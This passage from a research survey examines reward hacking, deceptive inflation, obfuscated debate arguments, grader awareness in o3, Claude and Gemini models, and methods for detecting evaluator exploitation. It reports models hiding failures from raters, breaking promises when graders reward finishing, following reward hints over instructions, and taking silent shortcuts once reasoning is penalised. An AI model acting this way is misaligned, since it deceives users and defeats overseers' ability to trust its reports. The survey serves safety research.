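In another of Williams and colleagues' simulations, all users shared a weakness. The policy tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error users couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn a thumbs-down, and the policy learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When a second model filtered out training conversations that it judged harmful, the policy learned to talk users out of the booking instead.

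*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a theory of raters who see only part of what happened. The rater considers every course of events that could have produced what they saw, and the score is the average value of those possibilities, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Training then maximises how good the work looks to the rater on average.

In their example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The rater reads a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, in which case a failed installation leaves the same log as no attempt at all. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure:

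| What happened with CUDA | What the log shows | True value | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed successfully | Success | 11 | 11 |
| Failed, error reported | Error | −4 | −4 |
| Failed, error hidden | Nothing | −5 | −2 |
| Never attempted | Nothing | 1 | −2 |

The silent log scores 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2, so hiding a failure scores two points higher than reporting it, although its true value is one point lower. If installation succeeds half the time, a policy that hides failures has an apparent value of 4.5 and a true value of 3, while an honest policy has 3.5 on both measures. If the evaluator assigns probability p to a hidden failure, the silent log scores 1 − 6p, and hiding scores higher than reporting as long as p is below 5/6.

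At 50%, the rater is most unsure which of the two explanations is true, and the policy benefits because the rater penalizes a possible failure less than a certain one. A rater who assumed the worst would give the silent log −5 and remove the incentive to hide. But suspicion can also distort honest work. Suppose installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the best choice is not to attempt it, and the rater's suspicion is 90%. The rater then gives −4.4 for leaving CUDA alone, while trying and reporting the result averages −2.5, so the policy will attempt an installation that will probably fail because the attempt shows that it isn't hiding anything.

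Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. They prove that when the same events always produce the same observations, a policy that maximises apparent value but not true value must show at least one of these behaviours, compared with a truly optimal policy that doesn't maximise apparent value.

Their model keeps the rater's suspicion fixed while the policy changes. If the rater knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would match. In practice, raters who discovered that silent logs usually meant hidden failures might become suspicious enough that hiding failures no longer improved the ratings. The designers could also correct for what the rater can't see. In small simulations where the rater's beliefs were known exactly, this correction produced the best policy in three of four cases. It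 failed in the case shown in the table because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, and the designers can't tell from the rater's choices how much each kind of success is worth.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Showing the rater everything doesn't help if there is too much to check. One proposed solution is *debate*, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides the winner. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the full argument may be too long for a person to read or even for a model to write, so the debaters break it into smaller claims. They follow one disputed claim at a time until they reach a step the judge can check. This works only if the honest debater can find the wrong step.

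In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Their example is a 2,048-bit number that quick tests show is not prime but that is extremely hard to factor. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. If the debaters keep dividing the ranges, almost any single claim the judge checks will be true.

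Barnes and Christiano also describe a general recipe. The debater chooses a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the claim supports the answer. After the debater repeats this many times, either the answer is right or the argument rests on many false claims that each sound reasonable.

The judge can't reject all long arguments, because honest and dishonest ones may look the same. If an argument has 100 steps and one error, checking one step at random finds the error 1% of the time. But if a judge is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps in an honest argument, the chance that all of them hold is about 37%. In both cases, one debater says there is probably a mistake somewhere and the other says there probably isn't.

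This is the clearest case where an evaluator's doubt would help a dishonest policy. Escalating a doubtful answer to a checker works when the checker can recognise the error, but here a checker who examines one step will almost always find that step correct. Training could favour such arguments through selection alone, since they win more often when opponents can't find the flaw. The experiments don't show that this happens, because the debaters were people trying to win, not trained policies.

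### Rewarding well-judged doubt

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the *prover*, breaks its answer into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a human judges the last one. The prover gains the size of the estimator's error if it names the right direction and loses that amount otherwise.

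Suppose a false answer rests on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify which. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still be certain that one of them is false, so the answer fails. If the prover picks a subclaim for a human to settle and claims that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, for an average of zero. Claiming that 90% is too high also averages zero. The prover can gain on average only if it has information about which subclaim is false that the estimator's probabilities leave out.

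In the full protocol, the prover also earns a small initial reward for agreeing with the estimator about the main answer. In later rounds, it can earn rewards when the estimator's new probabilities are inconsistent with its earlier ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover there is an estimator, with somewhat more computing power, that keeps the prover's average reward close to what its share of correct answers warrants. This holds even if the prover's arguments are obfuscated.

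For an honest prover to win, it must also be able to answer every subclaim in its argument, and the argument must be *stable*. This means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ · ε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the argument concludes that most studies find this. Overturning that conclusion requires a quarter of the favourable studies to be wrong, which gives ρ = 4. An argument that needs all ten of its steps to be true has ρ = 10.

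Fragility also weakens the training signal. The guaranteed reward for an honest prover is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. With d = 3, that is 1/256 for the drug argument and 1/10,000 for the ten-step one. A correct argument that is too fragile may lose, so training could teach a policy to avoid some correct arguments, much as strict judges taught policies to stop answering questions they could answer.

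The guarantee is so far only theoretical, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. Their proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but constructs it with a procedure that needs the true answers. Nobody can run that procedure in practice, so ordinary training would have to find an estimator. The estimator's size grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each round can have only a few. The proof also assumes the human's final judgement is correct, so a debate that ends on a claim about which people are confidently wrong will reward the wrong side.

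## What AI companies report about models that reason about their graders

Selection can explain most of the exploitation described so far, even in policies that had no concept of a grader. But it can reinforce the exploitation of flaws only if a policy happens to hit them. A policy that understood how it was being graded might find other flaws by reasoning about them, so low exposure would no longer offer much protection. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from AI companies, because outsiders rarely get access to a leading model during training.

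### What deliberate steering would require

A policy can deliberately steer toward an evaluator's weak spots only if it recognizes that its outputs are, or might be, graded and can predict which ones the grader would misjudge. For training to reinforce this behavior, acting on those predictions must earn more reward than doing the task honestly. The behavior affects users only if it persists after training, when there may be no grader.

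There is plenty of evidence that models suspect they are being graded. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares early and late checkpoints from one OpenAI training run. In the model's written reasoning, signs that it thought it was being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that receives a reward for accomplishing a mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. Training favours the violation whenever it yields a higher average reward after penalties. More training can make the agent less safe by teaching it to evade the monitor. Baum also argues that an agent able to tell safety training from task training can learn to follow the rules only during safety training.

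There is much less evidence that models predict their graders' errors. Researchers have deliberately produced this behaviour by teaching a model about errors in reward models and then training it to exploit some of them. The model then showed other behaviours that it believed reward models rated highly, although training had never reinforced them. Evidence from ordinary training is limited to a few transcripts and some indirect measurements. Companies have found less reasoning about graders in ordinary use than in training.

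### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about its grader. They fine-tune each copy on invented academic papers, news articles and textbooks written as though its belief were true, because a capable model may suspect a trick if the prompt simply states the belief.

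One copy of a model learns that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops, which do the same job in more lines. A second copy learns the reverse. Both copies then write code, and the measure is

grader gap = comprehension rate (grader likes them, leadership doesn't) − comprehension rate (leadership likes them, grader doesn't).

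If the copies use comprehensions 70% and 30% of the time, the gap is 40 percentage points. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have none. The opposing authority matters because a model that has read only about graders who like comprehensions might use them for other reasons. The documents might have made comprehensions more salient, or the model might have inferred that users like them too.

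The main tests used checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run in OpenAI's o3 line that included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues measured three coding style choices: list comprehensions or for-loops, single or double quotation marks, and two approaches to error handling. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When they set the other authorities against one another, the gaps stayed small and changed comparatively little. The model was therefore becoming more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to any authority the documents described.

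They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task was impossible without that tool. In one version, the documents implied that graders reward finishing the task at any cost and that the leadership wants honesty. The other version reversed this. The table shows how often Højmark and colleagues found that the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
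|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty earned reward, but much less honest under the other belief. A developer who tested it only under the first belief would have concluded that training had made it more honest. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

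To check the method, the team applied it to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. On list comprehensions, this training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had also judged that gpt-oss-120b had learned reward hacking more thoroughly. As a further check, the team trained three models to flatter the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model flattered, though the gaps were smaller for the model that flattered users.

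Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model may have a fixed habit of skipping difficult tests without representing a grader, and a reward-seeker may behave well because it thinks good behaviour earns reward. The 33-point gap in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b suggests that a publicly released model can also be sensitive to graders, but it comes from one coding habit in one model. These experiments show that beliefs about a grader can control behaviour, but they do not show that the model could work out where the grader was likely to make mistakes.

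### Reward hints against direct instructions

In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asks a late checkpoint for a random odd number. The prompt also contains what looks like stray metadata describing a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4.

Researchers who had studied the same training run built a toy environment around this kind of conflict and measured how often a model followed the hint about the reward instead of the instruction. The late checkpoint did so more often than the early checkpoint or the released version of o3. This held when they renamed the reward field and reworded the instruction, although the wording had a large effect on the rates. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned. It also followed hints written in a programming language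 designed to be hard to read, decoding them by reasoning alone.

The researchers then added audit warnings to the prompt. The late checkpoint followed the hint somewhat less often as the stated chance of an audit rose, but it sometimes still followed it when it was almost certain to be caught. In some of these cases, it reasoned that the threat of human review was probably a bluff. An agent that believed the warning and weighed the odds, as in Baum's analysis, should have stopped. The behaviour therefore looks more like a strong general preference for reward, backed by convenient reasoning, than a careful calculation of risk.

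The environment also makes exploitation unusually easy, because the prompt reveals what the grader rewards. The model doesn't have to discover a weakness, so the result is evidence about motivation, not skill at predicting errors. The released o3 had undergone safety training, which may have weakened the preference or taught the model to recognise this kind of trap. Researchers disagree about how much each effect contributed.

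### Looking for thoughts that a model doesn't write down

Anthropic has also searched the internal activity of its Claude models for grader awareness, and publishes the results in the system cards it releases with new models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that early in training, the model sometimes speculated in its written reasoning about what "the grader" would check, even though the prompt didn't mention grading. Many of these tasks involved operating ordinary software on a bare test machine, often with unusually detailed instructions, which may have given the model a clue that it was being graded. In one task, the user wanted a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model speculated that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date and considered how to satisfy that grader, instead of asking the user about the date.

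Anthropic found no clear cases of such open reasoning in the final model. It still considers the early examples concerning because they imply the model was prioritizing the appearance of success over actual success.

Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness of graders with a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that translates a model's internal activations into short descriptions. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and decoded the activations at 50 random points in each. A Claude-based classifier then flagged descriptions that were about a grader or a grading rubric. A second classifier labelled the awareness *exploitative* if the model appeared to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader instead of meeting the intended goal.

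About 5% of the episodes contained awareness that was both unspoken and unprompted. Exploitative awareness appeared in 0.5%, but that figure also includes episodes where the prompt mentioned grading, so it isn't a subset of the 5%. Anthropic thinks the 5% may be too low because the tool examined only a small fraction of each episode. It doesn't trust the method to give precise rates, and the tool can also invent content. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, adds that the evaluators came largely from the same model family as the model they assessed, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

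One of the 780 transcripts Anthropic reviewed from tests of dangerous capabilities comes closer to reasoning about a grader's weakness. In it, a version of Opus 4.8 without the usual safeguards faced two conflicting requirements. It favoured the one that was easier to check, reasoning that the grader would certainly mark a mistake there but probably couldn't verify the other. This was a single case in a test, so it shows that a model can reason this way, but not that training had rewarded it for doing so.

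### Awareness in coding environments

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 studies grader awareness in more depth, focusing on coding. Anthropic analyzed a different version of Mythos 5 and warns that results for the final model could differ significantly. It divided its training environments into those with a higher or lower risk of a model exploiting a language-model grader. It also separated exploitative awareness from *nominal* awareness, in which the model only registers that a grader exists.

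Most of the awareness was nominal, and almost all of it was unspoken. Nominal and exploitative awareness were both considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost exclusively there. Anthropic gives the rates only in a chart. Digital Applied (2026), a secondary summary of the card, reports awareness in about 24% of high-risk episodes and exploitative awareness in about 6%. These figures aren't comparable with the 5% and 0.5% for Opus 4.8, which came from a much broader sample of training.

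Anthropic checked the autoencoder against a simpler measure. It recorded the model's activations on a short phrase about writing code and on versions of the phrase that mentioned grading, then used the difference to find a direction in the activations associated with being graded. Activations from the high-risk environments pointed more strongly in this direction than those from the low-risk ones. Among high-risk episodes, the signal was also stronger in those the autoencoder had marked as grader-aware. Another method, sparse autoencoders, did not detect grader awareness.

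Awareness increased during training in the high-risk environments, with nominal awareness rising more than exploitative awareness. A monitor that looked for references to nonexistent guidelines in the written reasoning showed the same trend but flagged far fewer episodes, so a developer who relied only on that monitor would have greatly underestimated how common awareness was.

### What changes when awareness is suppressed

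To test whether the model's awareness of its grader affects its behaviour, Anthropic weakened the grader-related directions in the model's activations while it worked on a sample of high-risk coding tasks. The model became less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, praise its own conduct, or announce that it had followed the user's instructions. The part of the reward that depended on such behaviour also fell, most of all when Anthropic weakened the direction most specific to exploiting a language-model judge.

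This is unusually direct evidence that ordinary training can produce behaviour that depends on awareness of a grader, but the behaviour is mild. Anthropic found that suppressing this awareness mainly changed how the model presented its work, not how it solved the task, though it didn't measure other effects. Suppression also didn't severely increase misaligned tendencies. Anthropic has not yet tested whether strengthening grader awareness increases exploitation.

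Awareness was low in transcripts from Anthropic's everyday use of the model. But awareness doesn't fully explain why the model behaved differently in training. When Anthropic edited training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common and the reward fell, while measured awareness fell only modestly. The policy was evidently also responding to other features of the training prompts, as expected if the habits were learned.

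In a related experiment in the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic suppressed representations of being *tested* and found moderate increases in misaligned behaviour, including deception and leaving out important information. This suggests that believing it was being tested made the model somewhat more honest. But the intervention also reduced output quality, and suppressing unrelated directions usually had a similar but weaker effect, so part of the change may come from disrupting the model.

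### Training pressure on written reasoning

Google analysed an existing small training run, which wasn't part of any production model, to estimate what can happen when training acts directly on what a model writes in its reasoning. The results appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

During that run, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while terms related to hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

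The 61% fall measures vocabulary, so it doesn't mean that the model took or admitted to 61% fewer shortcuts. Suppose the model began with 100 shortcuts and mentioned about 89 of them. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, it would end with 126 and mention about 80. The number mentioned would have fallen by only a tenth, while the number of silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46.

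In a comparable run, the amount of hacking-related language stayed roughly constant after Google hid the reasoning. This supports Google's conclusion that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in such language. It doesn't show that the pressure caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway as training continued.

The model still took shortcuts, but it used the words that revealed them less often. Selection is enough to explain this. If training penalizes only the shortcuts a model admits, it reinforces silence, whether or not the model understands why. Escalation creates a similar incentive. Google's measurements don't show that the model intended to conceal anything.

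They do show how such pressure can weaken the evidence for detecting deliberate steering. Once training has discouraged certain words, their absence is weaker evidence of what the model is doing. Scores based on a model's internal activity could become less informative in the same way. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5's activations during most of its later training and sometimes fixed problems this revealed, but never used the monitoring scores directly as a reward.

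### Less worrying explanations

Reasoning about a grader may be harmless. A programmer who asks what the tests will check is often just trying to understand the task. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and collaborated with OpenAI on this work, uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given. It says metagaming "does not in itself cause harm" and is useful for many purposes, but that a model would need it to get around safeguards. A model can also reason about what its grader rewards and then disregard it.

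The researchers who reported the rise in metagaming also reported very little successful reward hacking over the same part of training. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical LessWrong post, re-examines their published transcripts. In one of them, the model answers a question from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances, so the task itself requires the model to reason about its situation. In deployment, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT responses in another sample. These figures cover only reasoning that the models wrote down.

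Models may also get the idea of a grader from ordinary text. Before reinforcement learning, a model is trained on text about school exams, marking schemes and software tests, as well as research on how developers train AI. A prompt that resembles an exam question could easily trigger those associations. This doesn't explain why the grader gap grew during reinforcement learning. Both explanations could be true if text gives the model an initial tendency to reason about graders and reinforcement learning strengthens it wherever it helps to earn reward.

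The reasoning may instead justify a choice that training had already made likely. In a comment on *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, the LessWrong version of the OpenAI post, one of the researchers says that the model often seems inclined to do what capabilities training favoured, and then looks for an interpretation in which the developers wanted that too. Baum's analysis suggests how such reasoning could arise even if nobody grades it, since training that rewards a violation also reinforces the reasoning that preceded it.

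A transcript in the Mythos 5 card fits this account. A coding agent found the finished solution to its task in the project's history, which it hadn't been forbidden to consult, and used it. In its written reasoning, the agent described this as ordinary engineering, but its decoded activations referred to making the work look like good practice rather than like an attempt to match the grader. Anthropic reads this as a sign that the model internally represented its explanation as a rationalisation, although the decoding tool's output isn't reliable enough to confirm this.

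In the reward-seeking experiments, the largest effect came from changing the late o3 checkpoint's beliefs about the grader, which moved its rate of broken promises from 9% to 87%. That is hard to explain if the model had only acquired a habit of finishing tasks and then made excuses for it. But several motives could produce the effect. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes between models that want high reward in the current episode, models that want training to reinforce each of their actions, and models that want developers to deploy them. All three might try to please the grader during training, yet behave differently once it is gone.

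In December 2026, Apollo Research and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make certain traits more common. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Apollo Research aims to identify which pressures increase a given trait, so that developers can address the cause. Applied to grader awareness, such measurements could help show whether the awareness itself earns reward or merely accompanies other behaviour that does.

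## Tests for detecting exploitation of the evaluator

Signs of grader awareness can help show whether a policy exploits its evaluator knowingly. Developers who only need to find exploitation can look for it before a training run, during the run, or afterward in the policy's outputs. Looking before the run saves the most compute, but it depends most on predicting what the exploits will look like.

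### Forecasts before training

An exposure audit predicts which flaw a policy will exploit first. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict the *onset* of exploitation, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of the policy's answers are exploits.

The policies write programs in two environments, each with a deliberate loophole. In one, the prompt names a function, run_tests(), that will check the solution but doesn't show its code, so the policy can write its own version that passes anything. In the other, a program earns full reward by passing the examples printed in the prompt, so the policy can memorise the example answers. Hidden tests check whether each program works.

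For each programming problem, SimHack tracks the probabilities that the policy's answer will be correct, an exploit or something else, without modelling the network's weights. Deng and colleagues estimate the initial probabilities by sampling the starting policy. At each simulated step, SimHack draws answers to a batch of problems and compares the rewards of answers to the same problem, as GRPO does. It then adjusts the probabilities for every problem, because a trick that earns reward on one can spread to others. Real training runs with a small model determine the size of these adjustments. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a range of times when exploitation is likely to begin.

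Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, then used it to predict onsets for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes, which differed in learning rate, problem order or number of answers per problem. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict five others gave an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67, probably because onset varies so much between runs. One recipe had zero error under both methods, presumably because exploitation never took over. Excluding that recipe raises SimHack's average error to about 12.9%. SimHack was barely better than the real runs at predicting how early the earliest fifth of onsets would come.

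The ten small runs took about as much compute as three runs of the larger model, so the method is most useful for comparing many recipes. Deng and colleagues used it to choose four problem orders, which delayed onset by 97% on average compared with four standard orders. The starting policy's exploit rate wasn't enough to predict onset, since some policies that exploited more at the start had a later onset.

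SimHack can forecast only exploits that a developer can already label. Here the loopholes were known and hidden tests supplied most of the labels.

Exploits may also be too rare at first for ordinary sampling to find any. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate such small probabilities with *importance sampling*, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects the estimate to account for this. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of gpt-oss-20b on examples of exploits that contained no reasoning. When this copy reasoned before answering, its reasoning often led to an exploit. They gave the opening words of that reasoning to the model under study and let it continue. Each resulting exploit counts as p/q, where p is the probability that the model under study would write the opening itself and q is the probability that the copy would. If p is one in a million and q is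 one in a hundred, the exploit counts as 1/10,000.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

Early estimates were up to 100,000 times too low, and later ones rose above 100%. A developer who relied on the first estimate would have expected no exploits in a million answers, but the measured rate implies about 290.

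The early estimates were too low because they counted mainly exploits that follow reasoning about exploitation. At checkpoint 15, 35 of the 56 exploits followed reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, only about a sixth did. The first exploits looked accidental, which fits selection better than deliberate steering. But the model learned by supervised fine-tuning on examples of exploits, and its prompts contained hints about the loopholes, so exploitation may develop differently under reinforcement learning.

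The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI compared 16 combinations of model and exploit type, six of which later exceeded a 10% exploit rate. The slope of the estimates over the first few checkpoints ranked all six above the other ten, an AUC of 1.00. But most of those ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the task was much easier than predicting what a single reinforcement learning run will do.

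### Distance from the starting model's outputs

During training, developers can check whether the policy's outputs have become unusual. KL divergence measures this using output probabilities, so it can be large even when only harmless wording has changed. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure the change inside a reward model. They train the reward model to compress each answer into a short list of numbers, keeping only what helps predict human preferences.

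They then calculate the mean μ and covariance Σ of these numbers for the starting model's answers. The *Mahalanobis distance* of a new answer with representation s is

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

The covariance scales each direction by how much the starting answers vary along it. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. A shift of 1 then counts as 0.5 in the first feature and 10 in the second. If the starting answers are normally distributed, their squared distances follow a known distribution. The test uses this distribution to flag any answer for which fewer than 1% of starting answers would be as far out, so the share of flagged answers should begin near 1%.

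In runs with an ordinary reward model, the share of flagged answers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues compared the flagged answers with ones that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking, and the labelled answers were consistently far from the starting ones. This held for four language models across 15 datasets. But GPT-4 used a list of known patterns, such as excessive caution and repetition, so the comparison doesn't show whether the distance would reveal a new kind of exploit. In an ordinary reward model's representation, outliers didn't reliably indicate reward hacking.

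The distance is also a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which connects it to pessimism. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the features, θᵀs, centred so that μ is zero. The training comparisons don't determine the weights exactly, but leave an ellipsoid of plausible values around the estimate θ̂. The lowest reward that any plausible weights give is

θ̂ᵀs − c · √(sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s),

where c depends on the size of the ellipsoid. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, so subtracting a multiple of the distance amounts to assuming the worst plausible weights. This derivation requires the answers in the training comparisons to resemble the starting model's answers. It also covers only uncertainty about the weights. If the reward model has discarded the feature that distinguishes a true citation from an invented one, the two answers have the same representation and the same distance.

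The test can also miss an exploit that the starting model already produced. The fluent arithmetic mistakes in Wang's experiments were common before training, so each would probably fall well within the range of the starting model's answers. The test may also flag good answers from a policy that has learned to solve problems the starting model never solved.

### Changing the form and keeping the content

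An *evaluator stress test* is a more direct experiment that uses a finished output. It changes features that shouldn't affect quality, such as formatting, checks that the content is the same, and scores the output again. If the score changes a lot, the evaluator was rewarding form. Su applied this principle by adding headings and bullet points to GPT-4o's inputs.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) compared such tests with human labels. On 1,200 language-model outputs, the test detected 78.6% of exploits (its recall), and 74.2% of the outputs it flagged were real exploits (its precision). For every 100 exploits, it caught about 79 and wrongly flagged about 27 honest outputs. If exploits were a tenth as common among the same number of honest outputs, it would catch about 8 and still wrongly flag about 27, so its precision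 would drop to about 22%. Early in training, exploits may be much rarer than that. However, Akter and colleagues report that warning signs appeared before quality declined.

They also report 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 episodes from games and control tasks. These figures are weaker evidence for stress tests, because an earlier version of the work, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), gave the same precision and recall on the same number of episodes for a set of six anomaly detectors. One detector flagged episodes with an unusual ratio of proxy to true reward, and another flagged a falling correlation between the two. Both need the true reward, which is usually unavailable when a developer most needs the test.

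A stress test can expose an error even when the evaluator is confident, because it measures changes in the score rather than the evaluator's uncertainty. But it can do this only if the error depends on something the test changes. If a judge accepts a wrong solution because the judge didn't check the sum, rewriting the solution in plainer prose won't fix the mistake and probably won't change the score.

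### Asking another model to find the exploit

Developers can also show a transcript to a language model and ask whether it contains reward hacking. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined 11 public datasets into one benchmark and tested six models on 5,021 examples from six of them. The detectors gave each example a probability of reward hacking, with 50% as the threshold. Five models completed the full test:

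| Detector | AUC | Clean examples flagged | Accuracy, MALT and TRACE | Accuracy, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

MALT and TRACE contain long transcripts of agents using tools, which is closest to how developers now train and deploy models. The four strongest detectors in the table were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on these transcripts than on the other sources, and found a much smaller share of the exploits. Tool use may not be the cause, because MALT and TRACE also differ from the other sources in length, type of exploit and method of labelling.

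The policy's written reasoning was a weak signal on its own. When Qwen 3.5 Flash saw only the reasoning, its AUC on a set of 800 examples fell from 0.977 to 0.645. Removing the reasoning lowered the AUC only to 0.950, and doing so helped a smaller Qwen model.

Quan and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model to detect exploitation six times, each time leaving out one source and testing on it. AUC rose on five of the sources but fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on the sixth. A detector can evidently learn what exploits look like in particular datasets without learning to recognise exploitation in general.

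The examples are also skewed towards recognisable exploits, such as hard-coded answers and altered tests. A high AUC on these doesn't show that a detector would flag an ordinary wrong solution that the judge accepted. The detector is itself a language-model judge, and the benchmark includes no policies trained to evade it.

### Does the judge's doubt point to its mistakes?

Escalation and many other safeguards rely on the assumption that an evaluator tends to be unsure where it is wrong. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested how well a judge's uncertainty identifies the cases worth checking. The judge, GPT-5, scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring answer was its choice. Reference scores showed which answer was best. The value of checking a prompt is the *gain*, the difference in reference score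 between the best answer and the judge's choice.

The margin between the two highest scores is a natural measure of uncertainty. Its correlation with the gain was −0.03, so checking the prompts with the smallest margins was hardly better than checking prompts at random. In a sample of 500 prompts, the two highest scores were tied 99% of the time because the judge used only about 20 different scores. Prompts with larger margins also had slightly fewer mistakes, but those mistakes were often more serious, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

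Two other measures worked better on the 500 prompts. One was the spread of the judge's scores when it scored each answer five times. The other was the width of the judge's stated 95% confidence range for the right score. Both had a correlation of about 0.26 with the gain, which explains about 7% of its variation. Checking the quarter of prompts with the widest ranges achieved 26% of the largest possible improvement over random checking, compared with 5% when the margin was used to choose prompts. On mathematics problems with known answers, the correlation for range width fell to 0.13.

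Even this overstates how well the judge's uncertainty predicts its errors. The width of its stated range correlated only 0.08 with whether it chose wrongly, but 0.34 with the size of the loss when it did. When Landesberg divided the prompts into five groups by the spread of repeated scores, groups with more spread tended to have slightly fewer mistakes. Both measures mainly identified prompts where a mistake would cause a large loss.

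No policy was trained against this judge, so the answers weren't selected to exploit its errors. Training could weaken the relationship by favouring errors on which the judge's uncertainty is low, or strengthen it by producing stranger answers. Adv-RM shows that training can strengthen it, since disagreement predicted quality well only for answers from a policy trained to seek disagreement.

### Which errors each test can find

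A useful test should flag wrong outputs whether or not the evaluator doubts them, and leave right outputs alone. In this comparison, the evaluator is "sure" when its score, stated range and repeated verdicts show no doubt:

| Test | Wrong, evaluator unsure | Wrong, evaluator sure | Right outputs it may flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score margin | Few | None | Close calls |
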